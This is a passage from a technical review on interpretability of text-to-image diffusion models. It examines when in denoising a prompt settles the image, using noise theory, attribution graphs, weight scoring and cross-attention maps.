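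The coarse-to-fine order isn't necessary for good images, at least in the experiments, which used images of up to 128 by 128 pixels and no text prompts. The reverse order may be much harder to learn. Falck and colleagues tried to generate fine detail first and failed, though they note that this doesn't prove it impossible. The frequency account still applies to Stable Diffusion and FLUX, which use ordinary noise.

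### When a choice between two alternatives closes

Frequencies don't tell us when "cat or dog" becomes settled, because cats and dogs differ at many frequencies at once. For that we need the second account. Its simplest case has one number per image and two equally common alternatives, at $+m$ and $-m$, each with negligible spread. After adding noise, the log-odds that a value $x$ came from the $+m$ mode are

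$$\log\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)} = \frac{(x+m)^2-(x-m)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2mx}{s^2}$$

A sample that came from $+m$ has $x = m + s\epsilon$, so its log-odds average $2m^2/s^2$ and have a standard deviation of $2m/s$. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) gives the same result for Gaussian clusters in many dimensions, where $2m$ is the distance between two centres. If the clusters have their own variance, it adds to $s^2$.

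| Half-distance $m$ | Noise $s$ | Average log-odds | Chance that the noisy value lies on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 2% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 2% |

At $s = 5$, the choice between the distant alternatives is nearly settled, while the choice between the close ones has hardly begun and reaches the same point only when the noise is ten times lower. In this sense, large differences are decided first, whatever their frequency.

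The ideal clean-image estimate in this example is $m\tanh(mx/s^2)$. While both modes are still plausible, the estimate stays near the middle, which is why early estimates look like blurry averages. The middle is stable when $s$ is greater than $m$. When $s$ drops below $m$, the estimate lies further from the middle than $x$ does, and denoising pushes $x$ towards one of the modes.

The window from log-odds of 0.5 to 8 spans a fourfold reduction in noise, for any $m$. A long run may take several steps to cross it, but a rectified-flow sampler that takes four equal steps goes from pure noise to $s = 3$ in its first step, which skips the whole range from $s = 20$ to $s = 5$. The theory assumes continuous denoising, so it gives no guarantee for steps this large.

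The two accounts usually agree because images have most of their power, and hence many of their largest differences, at low frequencies. But they can disagree when the differences are spread over many high frequencies. Suppose two fixed patterns differ only in fine texture, with a value of $+0.1$ in one and $-0.1$ in the other at each of 10,000 high frequencies. At $s = 5$, the signal-to-noise ratio at each frequency is only 0.0004. The squared values still add up to $m^2 = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$, so the log-odds average 8, as in the second row of the table. An ideal denoiser could therefore identify the pattern long before it could recover any single detail.

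### From odds to outcomes

These odds describe where a noisy value came from. They also apply to where generation will end if the denoiser is ideal and the sampler adds the right amount of fresh noise at each step, because sampling then runs the noising process backwards. So the probability that a half-finished image turns into a horse equals the probability that a noisy image like it came from a horse.

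*When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) measured the first probability directly in EDM, an NVIDIA model trained on CIFAR-10. Khilar paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels, restarted each image 12 times from each level with new noise, and classified the results. A choice counted as settled at a noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original outcome at that level and at every lower one. The choice between vehicle and animal settled at about twice the noise level of the choice of which animal.

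Deterministic DDIM, by contrast, has no randomness after the starting latent, so the network's activations can contain information about the final layout at the first step, before the theory's window closes, as Tinaz and colleagues found. Khilar also checked the comparison on a toy problem with an exactly known answer, where a stochastic sampler reproduced the data's transition levels with a ratio of 1.00 and a deterministic one gave 1.36. Windows calculated from data may therefore be noticeably inaccurate for deterministic trajectories.

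### Li and Chen's theorem

Real images form many nested groups, not two points. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) considers an experiment in which we add noise to an image and then denoise it. Suppose we start with images of brown cats and add enough noise to make them almost indistinguishable from noisy images of cats in general, while noisy cats of every kind still overlap very little with noisy images of other things. The paper proves that denoising then produces approximately a random cat. With less noise, the cat stays brown, and with more, the result may not be a cat at all.

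For Gaussian groups of equal, round shape, the lower limit depends mainly on the largest distance between the starting groups and the other cats, and the upper limit on the smallest distance from any cat to any non-cat. Li and Chen give both limits as logarithms of these distances, but their time variable is itself roughly the logarithm of $s$, so the critical noise is proportional to distance, as in the two-mode example. In a simulation with four clusters centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, samples from one cluster stayed there after a little noise, spread to its near neighbour after more, and reached all four only after a great deal. Li and Chen extend this to trees of groups, in which generation follows one branch at each split.

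The theorem guarantees a window only if the lower limit is below the upper one, and ordinary categories may not meet this condition. A white cat on snow could be closer, in latent space, to a white dog on snow than to a black cat on a couch. The theorem then wouldn't guarantee a window for "cat" as a whole, although there might be one for "white animal on snow". The theorem also assumes a perfect denoiser and distinct groups. Li and Chen point out that it doesn't cover features that vary continuously, such as height or orientation.

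They ran the experiment on 250 images of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 500 steps and labelling the results automatically with CLIP. Increasing the noise from 480 steps to 490 reduced agreement with the original background by 25%. Agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490. Colour intensity changed less abruptly, between 450 and 470. During generation, background and size were therefore decided before colour. For portraits of laboratory technicians, a prompt that leaves gender open, agreement on gender dropped from over 80% to roughly 50% between steps 80 and 84 of 100. These changes are quite sharp, but the results come from two prompts and an automatic labeller.

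### Phase transitions in trained models

Physicists treat the moment when the middle becomes unstable as a phase transition, like the one in which a cooling metal becomes magnetized in one direction or the other. When the transition separates classes of images, they call it speciation. Work in 2025 and 2026 has mainly added ways to locate such transitions in trained networks.

Handke and colleagues track how much uncertainty remains about a class or prompt once the noisy latent is known. Uncertainty falls fastest in the window where the average log-odds are of order 1. Whether this transition becomes sharper as images get larger depends on how one measures time. The window becomes relatively narrower with more dimensions on the time scale of one common noise process, but not on that of another. In terms of $s$, the window covers a similar ratio of noise levels in both processes.

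On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Handke and colleagues compared the prompt "a wooden chair" with versions that added one attribute. Blue walls and a black-and-white style became distinguishable early, and a window or a cat later. This is the most relevant of the tests for attribution because the rate at which uncertainty falls depends on a direct effect of the prompt, the squared difference between the network's outputs for the two prompts from the same latent. The formula weights this difference by the remaining uncertainty about which prompt was used, so a large difference late in generation contributes little if the latent already makes the prompt clear. They caution that errors in the network's predictions can distort the curves and that adding a phrase may change more in the image than the intended attribute.

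They also tested guidance on a small version of EDM2, a successor to EDM trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. When guidance acted throughout generation, uncertainty about the class fell at higher noise levels than it did without guidance. A guided model's windows therefore depend on the guidance as well as on the training data.

*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) connects the transition to spatial frequency. In a network that works locally and treats all positions alike, the unstable directions are waves across the image, and the lowest frequencies become unstable first. In models trained on small pictures of clothing and on ImageNet, low frequencies became less stable just as patterns began to form, as expected.

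Ambrogioni then applied a short pulse of guidance at the critical noise level in EDM2. For nearly all of the ten classes tested, the images matched their intended class better than with an equal pulse at a random level. This is evidence from an intervention, but the comparison is fairly weak because the random levels were uniform in noise strength, and many may have been too high for guidance to have much effect. Ambrogioni also warns that latent models such as Stable Diffusion may behave differently.

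Steps before the first transition should be mostly unnecessary. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, found the noise level at which a statistical test can no longer distinguish noised images from pure noise, and started generation there. On ImageNet, this cut the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2 from 250 steps to 175, with an FID of 3.37 compared with 3.42 for the full run. The skipped steps therefore weren't needed when the remaining ones still received the class label.

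Khilar tested how well the theory of ideal denoisers describes real ones by comparing models with their own training data. EDM's choices were settled at the noise levels predicted from its data, once Khilar corrected for the model generating some classes too often. An older DDPM model's choices were settled about 20% later than predicted. The training data alone can therefore give good predictions for a well-trained model, at least for small images generated without prompts.

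### What the prompt adds, and what the theory leaves out

In the two-mode example, as in Kim and colleagues' simplified model, the prompt sets the prior odds. If "cat" is the $+m$ mode and the prompt makes it 99 times as likely as the alternative, the log-odds become

$$\log 99 + \frac{2mx}{s^2} \approx 4.6 + \frac{2mx}{s^2}$$

Suppose the latent is typical for a cat, $x = m = 10$, and we replace the prompt with one that favours the alternative by 99 to 1. At $s = 20$ the log-odds are $0.5 - 4.6 = -4.1$, and the probability of a cat is under 2%. At $s = 5$ they are $8 - 4.6 = 3.4$, and the probability is about 97%. The new prompt contributes the same $-4.6$ in both cases, but at $s = 5$ the latent outweighs it. A carried effect can take over from a direct one in this way, which suggests that a late change of prompt will often fail. Experiments can test this by measuring when concepts lock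 in.

The prediction holds only if the prompt leaves some probability for a cat. If the prompt ruled cats out completely, an ideal denoiser would move even an obvious cat towards the nearest image without one. After a prompt switch, a real network also receives a latent that the new prompt would rarely have produced, and its training does little to determine its output there.

The theory also treats the denoiser as a single function. Two networks could compute the same function while using the word "cat" in different layers, and their windows would be identical. The odds don't separate the effects of individual words in a prompt either. In "a cat on a red couch", the word "couch" may make a cat more likely, since cats often sit on couches in photographs. We might establish that the choice of a cat was settled between the fifth and tenth steps and still not know which of the two words settled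 it, or through which attention layer.

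## Attribution graphs computed at each denoising step

We can use the theory to estimate when it becomes settled that an image will show a cat, but not which word or layer caused this. To find that out, researchers have to trace the computation inside a step. The most detailed attempt so far is DifFRACT, in which Mazur and colleagues build attribution graphs for the diffusion transformer FLUX.1 [schnell]. This model makes an image in only four steps, so they could compute a graph for the same feature at every step and compare the results.

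### Transcoders for two streams

In the first 19 of the model's 57 blocks, image patches and text tokens pass through separate MLP sublayers, forming an image stream and a text stream that exchange information only through joint attention. The other 38 blocks process patches and tokens together. Mazur and colleagues trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks, or 32 in all. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, and on average at most 1.2% of them fire at any one position.

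The inputs to an MLP look very different at high and low noise, so each transcoder also receives the noise level $t$. A small network turns $t$ into a scale and a shift for every input channel, and the transcoder then computes

$$x' = x \odot \big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t), \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x' + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

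where $x$ is the MLP's input, $z$ the list of feature activations, $\hat{y}$ the prediction of the MLP's output, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. All four steps share one dictionary, so we can look up the same feature at each step. Its output vector in $W_{\text{dec}}$ never changes, although the input pattern that activates it can change with $t$.

The noise level mattered only for the text transcoders. Without it, the one in block 6 (counting from 0) had twice the error, and the one in block 12 needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. The image transcoders did about equally well with or without it.

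When all 32 transcoders replaced their MLPs throughout generation, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The composition stayed mostly the same, but textures and small objects changed. The transcoders alone therefore only roughly approximate the model, so the graphs need error terms to account for the difference.

### Building one graph

Suppose we want to explain a feature for cat eyes at one image patch in block 12, during the second step. We run the original network once on the prompt and the current latent, and record its activations. We then build a "local replacement model", which freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors, as in the language-model graphs, and replaces every MLP with its transcoder plus the recorded error.

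On this one input, the replacement gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. As long as the same features stay active, the target's preactivation (its value before the ReLU) is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and inputs, plus a constant.

The check for rounding errors also illustrates the chain rule. Mazur and colleagues used the replacement model at one of the four steps and the original model at the other three. The mean squared difference in the final latent was 0.025 when they replaced the first step and 0.00008 when they replaced the last. The initial rounding errors may have differed in size, but later steps can clearly amplify a small disturbance made at the first.

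As in the language-model graphs, a source feature $s$ contributes its activation times the strength of its connection to the target $f$. This strength, called the virtual weight, is

$$w_{s \to f} = (g \odot m)^{\top} d_s$$

Here $d_s$ is the source's output vector. The factors $m$ scale the MLP's output before the block adds it to the running state, and $g$ is the gradient of the target's preactivation with respect to that state. If a text feature has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of −0.5, it lowers the target's preactivation by 1.5. The contributions of error terms and input vectors are computed from the same gradient. Because the frozen attention layers mix the two streams, an edge can run from a word to an image patch or from an image patch to a word.

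One backward pass gives all the edges into one feature. Each source has its own sources, and tracing them all would take far too long, so the program starts with the target and drops contributions smaller than 0.001. It ranks the remaining features by how strongly they influence the target through the graph built so far, traces the top 50, and repeats until it has used 1,000 backward passes. Features that it found but didn't trace go into separate error nodes. Each graph took 30 to 60 minutes on one H100 GPU, including a validation test, with a median of 40 minutes. Raising the limit from 500 passes to 1,500 doubled the size of the final graph but improved its accuracy only slightly.

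At this point a graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature counts separately at every patch. The program merges these copies by adding up their contributions, which leaves about 900 nodes. Contributions of opposite sign can cancel, but each merged node keeps a map of where its feature fired. For each stream, pruning then keeps the most influential nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the target, and the edges that account for 98% of the influence that remains. It always keeps error nodes. The median result for an image feature has 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges, so a researcher still has to group similar features and choose which paths to examine.

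To test the graphs, Mazur and colleagues switched off single features in the original model and measured how much other features changed. Over 86 graphs, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. The language-model graphs described earlier reached 0.72 in a similar test. Mazur and colleagues measured effects only within a single denoising step, so their results don't show whether a graph predicts effects on later steps.

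### From text to image

To compare the steps, Mazur and colleagues chose 20 pairs of a prompt and an image-stream target, and computed a graph for each pair at each of the four steps. In these 80 graphs, they added up the absolute weights of all edges and calculated how much of the total came from sources in each stream. They also counted the edges that cross from one stream to the other.

The average text share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, and cross-stream edges fell from 14.9% to 2.0% of all edges. Both shares fell for all 20 pairs. The researchers then repeated the study on FLUX.1 [dev], which has the same architecture but takes 50 steps, and on SD3.5-medium, a Stable Diffusion 3 family model that takes 40. For each model, they picked four steps with the same noise levels as FLUX.1 [schnell]'s. The table gives the image stream's share of attribution, with the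 share of cross-stream edges in brackets.

| Noise level $t$ | FLUX.1 [schnell] | FLUX.1 [dev] | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% (14.9%) | 22.1% (10.7%) | 8.5% (21.5%) |
| 0.75 | 71.4% (9.4%) | 80.4% (5.4%) | 31.0% (20.3%) |
| 0.5 | 88.9% (3.3%) | 89.2% (3.3%) | 43.8% (18.3%) |
| 0.25 | 94.6% (2.0%) | 93.9% (2.2%) | 63.9% (12.4%) |

In FLUX.1 [schnell], most of the change happens between the first and second steps. FLUX.1 [dev] changes similarly, but its second graph is from the 20th step, so the shift could have happened at any point in between. FLUX.1 [dev]'s higher starting value comes from six targets that were barely active at the first step.

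In SD3.5-medium, attribution shifts only about halfway from the prompt to the image, and the amount varies widely between targets. At the last of the four noise levels, the image share averaged 64% across the 20 targets but was above 90% for 6 of them. A direct path from the encoded prompt still carried 17% of the attribution at that point, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models. The prompt may matter for longer in this model. However, its graphs are also less accurate, and their rank correlation with measured effects fell from 0.68 at the first step to 0.50 at the last one tested. The models also differ in architecture and guidance, so we can't say what causes the difference.

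Each graph also explains the patch where the target feature was strongest at its step, so the four graphs for one pair may concern different parts of the picture.

The text share can differ from the prompt's share, because the calculation sorts edges by the stream that contains their source, and the information may have come from the other stream. For example, if the word "cat" activates a fur feature in the image stream in block 5, and that feature activates the cat-eyes feature in block 12, the edge from fur to eyes counts towards the image share, even though the prompt activated the fur feature within the same step. The text share can therefore understate even the direct effect of the prompt. An edge between two text features also counts towards the text share even if it has little influence on the target. The total influence of the prompt's tokens on the target, along all paths, would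 be a better measure of the direct effect.

The graphs omit the carried effect entirely, as in the three-step example. From the second step on, they attribute to the image stream whatever the prompt has already added to the latent, so the prompt could have determined nearly everything in the picture despite the 94.6% at the last step.

### Suppressing the cat early or late

An intervention gives better evidence about timing. Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations of the text-stream features for "cat" by −30, either at the first two steps or at the last two. They used 12 prompts with three seeds each, and three annotators judged the 36 images per condition without knowing which condition each image came from. Early suppression removed the cat from 72.2% of the images, while late suppression removed it from none.

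The features worked normally at the other two steps. So in 26 of the 36 images, the last two steps did not restore the cat even though the text stream still represented it. We don't know why the cat still appeared in the other ten. The suppression may have been too weak, or the later steps may have restored the cat.

The late result is more convincing than the early one. Multiplying a feature by −30 does much more than switch it off, so the early result might overstate how much the model normally depends on these features. But even this strong intervention had no visible effect late in generation. By then, the cat seems to depend on the latent rather than on the text features in the first 16 blocks. The graphs change most between the first and second steps, but the test doesn't separate those steps.

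### A white stop sign

Simpler experiments had already suggested that the prompt matters early in denoising. An attribution graph also shows the path by which the prompt affects the image. For example, FLUX.1 [schnell] often generates a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for a red feature in the image stream, features on the words "stop sign" strengthen the red feature and features for "white" weaken it, but the "stop sign" features have the larger effect. An attention map could show that a patch attends to "stop sign", but not that this makes the patch redder.

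Mazur and colleagues tested this on three prompts with unusual colours, using 30 seeds per prompt. When they suppressed only the red feature, a minority of the images had the requested colour. When they also suppressed three of the text features that the graph had linked to red, 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each prompt did.

Changing four features might work better than changing one, no matter how the four are chosen. The researchers therefore compared several ways of choosing the three additional features, on eight prompts with 30 seeds each. The strongest alternative was co-activation, which picks the text features that most often fire with the red feature.

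| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows isn't statistically significant. The graph's choice seems to damage the object less often, but this result depends heavily on individual prompts. Of the roughly 33 objects it destroyed, 30 were blue strawberries, which failed on every seed. When a vision-language model relabelled the images, the gap in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

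The graph had a clearer advantage in the other two models. On FLUX.1 [dev], it produced the requested colour in 81.9% of the images that were red without intervention, compared with 62.7% for co-activation. On SD3.5-medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%. The graph also destroyed fewer objects, although it still destroyed a third of them on SD3.5-medium.

This is reasonable evidence that the graphs find real causes, which activation alone can miss. It doesn't show when those causes act, because the researchers suppressed the features at every step.

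### What one graph leaves out

The target of each graph is a single feature in the first 16 blocks. The graph does not cover that feature's effect on the picture, which passes through at least 41 more blocks in the same step and then through all the later steps.

Each graph also leaves part of its target unexplained. For image-stream targets, features account for 46% of the preactivation (after subtracting the constant), error nodes for 30% and inputs for 12%. The rest is lost to thresholds and pruning. For text-stream targets, features account for 84%. An error node has no sources, so tracing stops there. If someone linked four graphs in a row and each lost 30% to error nodes, only 24% of the final target would be traceable to the first step. The real figure would probably be lower, because the features inside each graph also have error nodes among their sources.

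Freezing the attention weights also limits what these graphs can explain. Given the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 [schnell] usually draws a cat. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature for emptiness that fired on "without", so the text stream did represent the negation. But when they amplified this and related features, only 12.5% of images had no cat, compared with 8.75% without intervention. They conclude that the information doesn't get from the text stream to the image stream. Explaining why the image patches fail to pick it up partly requires explaining the attention weights, which the graph takes as given.

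The examples also come from an exploratory search. The researchers looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They chose the graphs before knowing whether the interventions would work, which avoids the worst kind of selection bias, but the successful cases may not be typical.

### The cost of a graph for every step

At 40 minutes per graph, following one target through the four steps of FLUX.1 [schnell] takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. At the same rate, a 50-step model would take about 33 GPU-hours. Mazur and colleagues timed the other two models on an older A100 processor. A graph took 46 minutes on average for FLUX.1 [dev] and 23 minutes for SD3.5-medium, so one target would take about 38 hours over 50 steps of the first and 15 hours over 40 steps of the second. Repeating the 20-target study at every step of a 50-step model,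 at 40 minutes per graph, would take almost a month on one processor.

Perhaps not every step needs its own graph. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) compared a video model's activations over 50 steps and found that blocks 10 to 25 computed nearly the same features from step to step. After some fine-tuning, the model could skip its middle layers in all but the first five steps. If image models behave similarly, a few graphs early in generation and a few later might be enough. But similar features at two steps can come from different sources. For example, a cat feature can depend first on the word "cat" and later on the latent. The large shift in the FLUX graphs is this kind of change.

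### Linking the graphs

Attribution graphs computed separately for every denoising step would still leave out the effects carried from one step to the next unless someone joined the graphs. No published work appears to have done this.

Three papers come closest to computing attribution graphs at each denoising step. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) traces whole trajectories to training data, not to features or prompt words. For language models, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each step in a chain of reasoning, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds one for each sentence by tracing selected words. Both language-model methods have readable text between one graph and the next, which a diffusion model's latents don't provide.

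For a rectified-flow model, part of the link is simple arithmetic. Each step subtracts an update from the latent, so the latent entering step $k$ is the starting noise minus all the updates so far:

$$x_k = x_0 - \sum_{j<k} h_j\,v_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the size of step $j$ and $v_j$ the network's output at that step. The network first multiplies this latent by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant $b$. If $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to the result, the contribution of the latent in the graph for step $k$ is

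$$g^{\top}(W x_k + b) = g^{\top} W x_0 \;-\; \sum_{j<k} h_j\, g^{\top} W v_j \;+\; g^{\top} b$$

This divides credit for the latent exactly among the starting noise, the update from each earlier step and a constant. It needs only quantities the program already has or could easily save. The individual terms may be hard to interpret because every update also removes some of the starting noise, so large terms of opposite sign could cancel.

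Explaining each update is harder. The term for the first step measures how much the late cat-eyes feature depends on that step's update, but not whether the prompt or the noise led the network to make it. We would need a graph whose target is $g^{\top} W v_j$, a number computed from the network's final output at step $j$, to determine that. Such a graph would have to cover all 57 blocks. Mazur and colleagues estimate that the later part of the network would need 38 more transcoders, which was beyond their computing budget.

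*Chipmunk* (2025), which presents a method for speeding up diffusion transformers, gives a formula that would divide the updates further. The formula expresses the latent as a sum of scaled outputs from the attention and MLP layers of all earlier steps, so it could be used to work out which layers produced a given part of the latent. However, the scaling factors depend nonlinearly on the prompt and the latent, so the formula doesn't explain what caused a layer to produce its output.

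One could also save effort by ignoring how later steps respond to earlier content. *Where Detectors Fail* (Dou et al., 2026) does this when fine-tuning an image generator, by blocking the gradient at the network's input. In a linked graph, this would leave out some of the credit due to earlier steps. If a faint cat shape from the first step caused the network to draw whiskers at the third, the first step would get no credit for the whiskers.

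A fully linked graph would still hold attention patterns fixed at every step. Changing a word in the prompt would change the first latent and the attention patterns at all later steps. The graph would miss these changes in attention, so researchers would have to test its predictions by changing the prompt and generating the image again.

### Scoring weights instead of tracing paths

A much cheaper approach gives each of the model's weights a score and doesn't trace any paths. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, call it component attribution. The score of a weight $w_i$ for a concept is

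$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_{z_t,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) \big\rVert^2$$

The quantity $J$ is the average squared difference between the network's outputs for the empty prompt and for the concept as prompt. The score estimates how much $J$ would fall if the weight were set to zero, with the output for the empty prompt held fixed. Computing the scores for one concept and editing the model takes about 66 seconds, because the method doesn't need to generate an image for every weight.

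Both outputs start from the same noisy latent, so $J$ measures the prompt's direct effect but not the carried effect. The average also covers all noise levels, so each weight gets a single score for all denoising steps. A weight that matters a great deal at the first few steps can score the same as one that matters a little at every step.

To check the scores, Nguyen and colleagues took ten objects in turn and zeroed the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that scored highest for each one, about 0.1% of the total. On average, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the targeted object fell from 78% to 2%, while the share for the other nine objects fell from 78% to 71%. They also found weights that suppress a concept. Zeroing these raised the share of images with a recognisable cassette player from 7% to 28%.

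The scores identify weights that matter for the final image. But the experiment keeps these weights at zero throughout generation, so it can't show at which steps they matter. Nguyen and colleagues leave the analysis of particular stages to future work. A simple extension would average $J$ over a narrow range of noise levels for each stage, giving each stage its own score. These scores would still measure direct effects, and testing them would require zeroing the weights at some steps and restoring them at others.

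The results also depended on the type of layer, and the figures above are for MLP layers. When the researchers instead removed high-scoring weights from the cross-attention layers, the classifier still recognised the target object in 25% of images, and recognition of the other objects fell to 42%. The cross-attention weights, through which the prompt influences the image in Stable Diffusion, seem to serve many concepts at once, which makes it hard to remove one concept by deleting them.

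## Cross-attention maps and experiments that alter them

An attribution graph takes the attention weights as given. The cross-attention weights are the easiest part of the model to inspect, because each one connects a location in the image with a prompt token. Since 2022, researchers have turned them into heat maps, tracked them across denoising steps, and altered them to see how the image changes.

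### A heat map for each word

The attention map for a word such as "cat" is a grid showing the weight that each image position gives to that word in a cross-attention layer. The map is bright where the weight is high. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and there is a separate map for every head, layer and denoising step.

Tang, Pandey and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined these into one map per word for Stable Diffusion. Their method, diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), enlarges every map to the same size and adds them up:

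$$D_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{i} A_{w,i,k}(x,y)$$

Here $A_{w,i,k}$ is the enlarged map of word $w$ in layer $i$ at step $k$. The method uses attention because two more direct approaches were impractical. Gradients would have required a backward pass for every pixel over all the steps, and altering the prompt produced very different images in pilot tests.

The sum over $k$ discards timing. Suppose that in a single layer, an image position gives "cat" a weight of 0.5 during the first ten of 50 steps and "couch" a weight of 0.5 during the last ten, and that each word's weight is zero at all other steps. Both words score 5 at that position.

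To check DAAM's maps, Tang and colleagues outlined the objects in generated images by hand and measured the match as average precision, a score out of 100. On images made from ordinary captions, DAAM scored 53.7 for 80 common kinds of object. A random half of the image scored 14.1, and the best of three segmentation models trained on those 80 kinds scored 79.4. When the test included every countable noun, DAAM scored 45.4 and the best trained model scored 24.1.

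### How the maps change from step to step

Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept DAAM's maps separate for each step. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30 steps, and generated images for 60 prompts from the same 16 random seeds. One of their measures is entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of a word's attention that falls on position $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

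An even spread over $n$ positions gives $\log n$, so a lower value means a more concentrated map. They also measured how much each map differs from the next.

Early in generation, each word's attention is spread widely and the maps change a lot between steps, but these changes shrink steadily towards the end. For the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" concentrates on the fruit by the last step, and the map for "table" covers the surface around it. The researchers divide generation into four named phases only to make their interface easier to read. They don't claim that the model has four stages, or that other models and samplers behave the same way.

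Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition*, found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Across 1,000 captions and 25 denoising steps, the difference between consecutive cross-attention maps approached zero within five to ten steps. They included the value vectors in each map, so they measured what the layers pass to the image, not just the attention weights.

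Averaging over layers can also hide changes. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) examined a video model that takes 15 steps. Attention in the first few layers was brightest during the last three steps, while attention in the last few layers was brightest during the first three. The composition seemed fixed from the earliest steps, though this is a visual impression, not a measurement.

Text may still matter after the cross-attention maps settle. A layer whose output no longer changes may be adding the same cat-related vector at every step, and the image may depend on that vector.

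### Why attention weight is not causal effect

A token's contribution to an image position is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector. Suppose a position gives a comma a weight of 0.6 and "cat" a weight of 0.1, and the comma's value vector has length 0.1 while that of "cat" has length 3. Their contributions have lengths 0.06 and 0.3, so "cat" contributes five times as much with a sixth of the weight. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026) located concepts in the matrices that produce and transform the values, which an attention map doesn't show. By nullifying selected components of these matrices, they removed chosen concepts about as well as existing methods do.

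The weights at a position must also sum to one, so a head still assigns attention to some tokens when it uses nothing from the prompt. This makes one of DAAM's best-known results hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues found that the maps of punctuation marks and conjunctions covered 37% to 44% of the image, more than those of nouns, and concluded that these tokens influence the image most. To establish that, they would have had to remove tokens such as commas from the prompt and compare the resulting images.

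A third problem, the most serious for timing, is that the queries come from the image. By step 40 of 50, the cat-shaped part of the latent produces queries that match the key of "cat", so the map will outline the cat even if the word had its whole effect thirty steps earlier. DAAM's good segmentation scores therefore show that the maps locate the cat, but not that the word is still helping to produce it. Xiao and Legrady also warn that people may mistake such maps for proof of causation.

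An attention pattern is sometimes part of the cause of an output. In *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, Li and Wang studied a small transformer with 36 cross-attention heads, using about 1,000 synthetic prompts about the positions of objects. Two heads in the early layers turned the words for a spatial relation into a directional pattern over an eight-by-eight grid. When they set the output of one of these heads to zero, spatial accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

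In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) applied a broader test of the same kind. They scored every head for its relevance to a concept such as colour, then checked the scores by weakening the heads in order of relevance. Attention can therefore be part of an explanation, but only an intervention can confirm it. Neither test was designed to show at which denoising steps the heads matter.

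### Copying attention maps into another image

The first well-known intervention on timing came from image editing. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) wanted to change one word of a prompt and keep the rest of the picture. Reusing the starting noise with a deterministic sampler isn't enough. When they changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" this way, the new cake had a completely different shape and setting.

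Their solution generates both images side by side from the same noise. At each of the first $K$ steps, the program replaces the new image's attention weights $M_k^*$ with the original's $M_k$, but keeps the new prompt's values $V^*$:

$$\text{output}_k = \begin{cases} M_k\,V^* & \text{if } k \le K \\ M_k^*\,V^* & \text{if } k > K \end{cases}$$

Each word in the new prompt thus adds its content at the location set by the original image. With this change, the pumpkin cake kept the lemon cake's layout, and even the lemons in the background became pumpkins. By copying only the map for "butterfly", the researchers could keep the butterfly and change what it was sitting on.

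They then varied $K$ from none of the steps to all of them. For a prompt that changed "bicycle" to "car", copying no maps gave an unrelated scene with a car. More copying preserved more of the original, and an intermediate cut-off gave a car in the original scene. Copying at every step turned the car back into a bicycle. The maps alone could override the word in the prompt, which is strong evidence that the maps have a causal effect.

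Hertz and colleagues concluded that the early steps determine the composition, but their experiment is limited evidence for this. They judged the results by eye, on Imagen. More importantly, they always began copying at the first step, so they never compared ten early steps with ten late ones. The copied maps also depend on the original image's latent, so they transfer layout that the noise and the old prompt had already created, along with the old prompt's direct effect at that step.

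### Giving the model text for only part of the run

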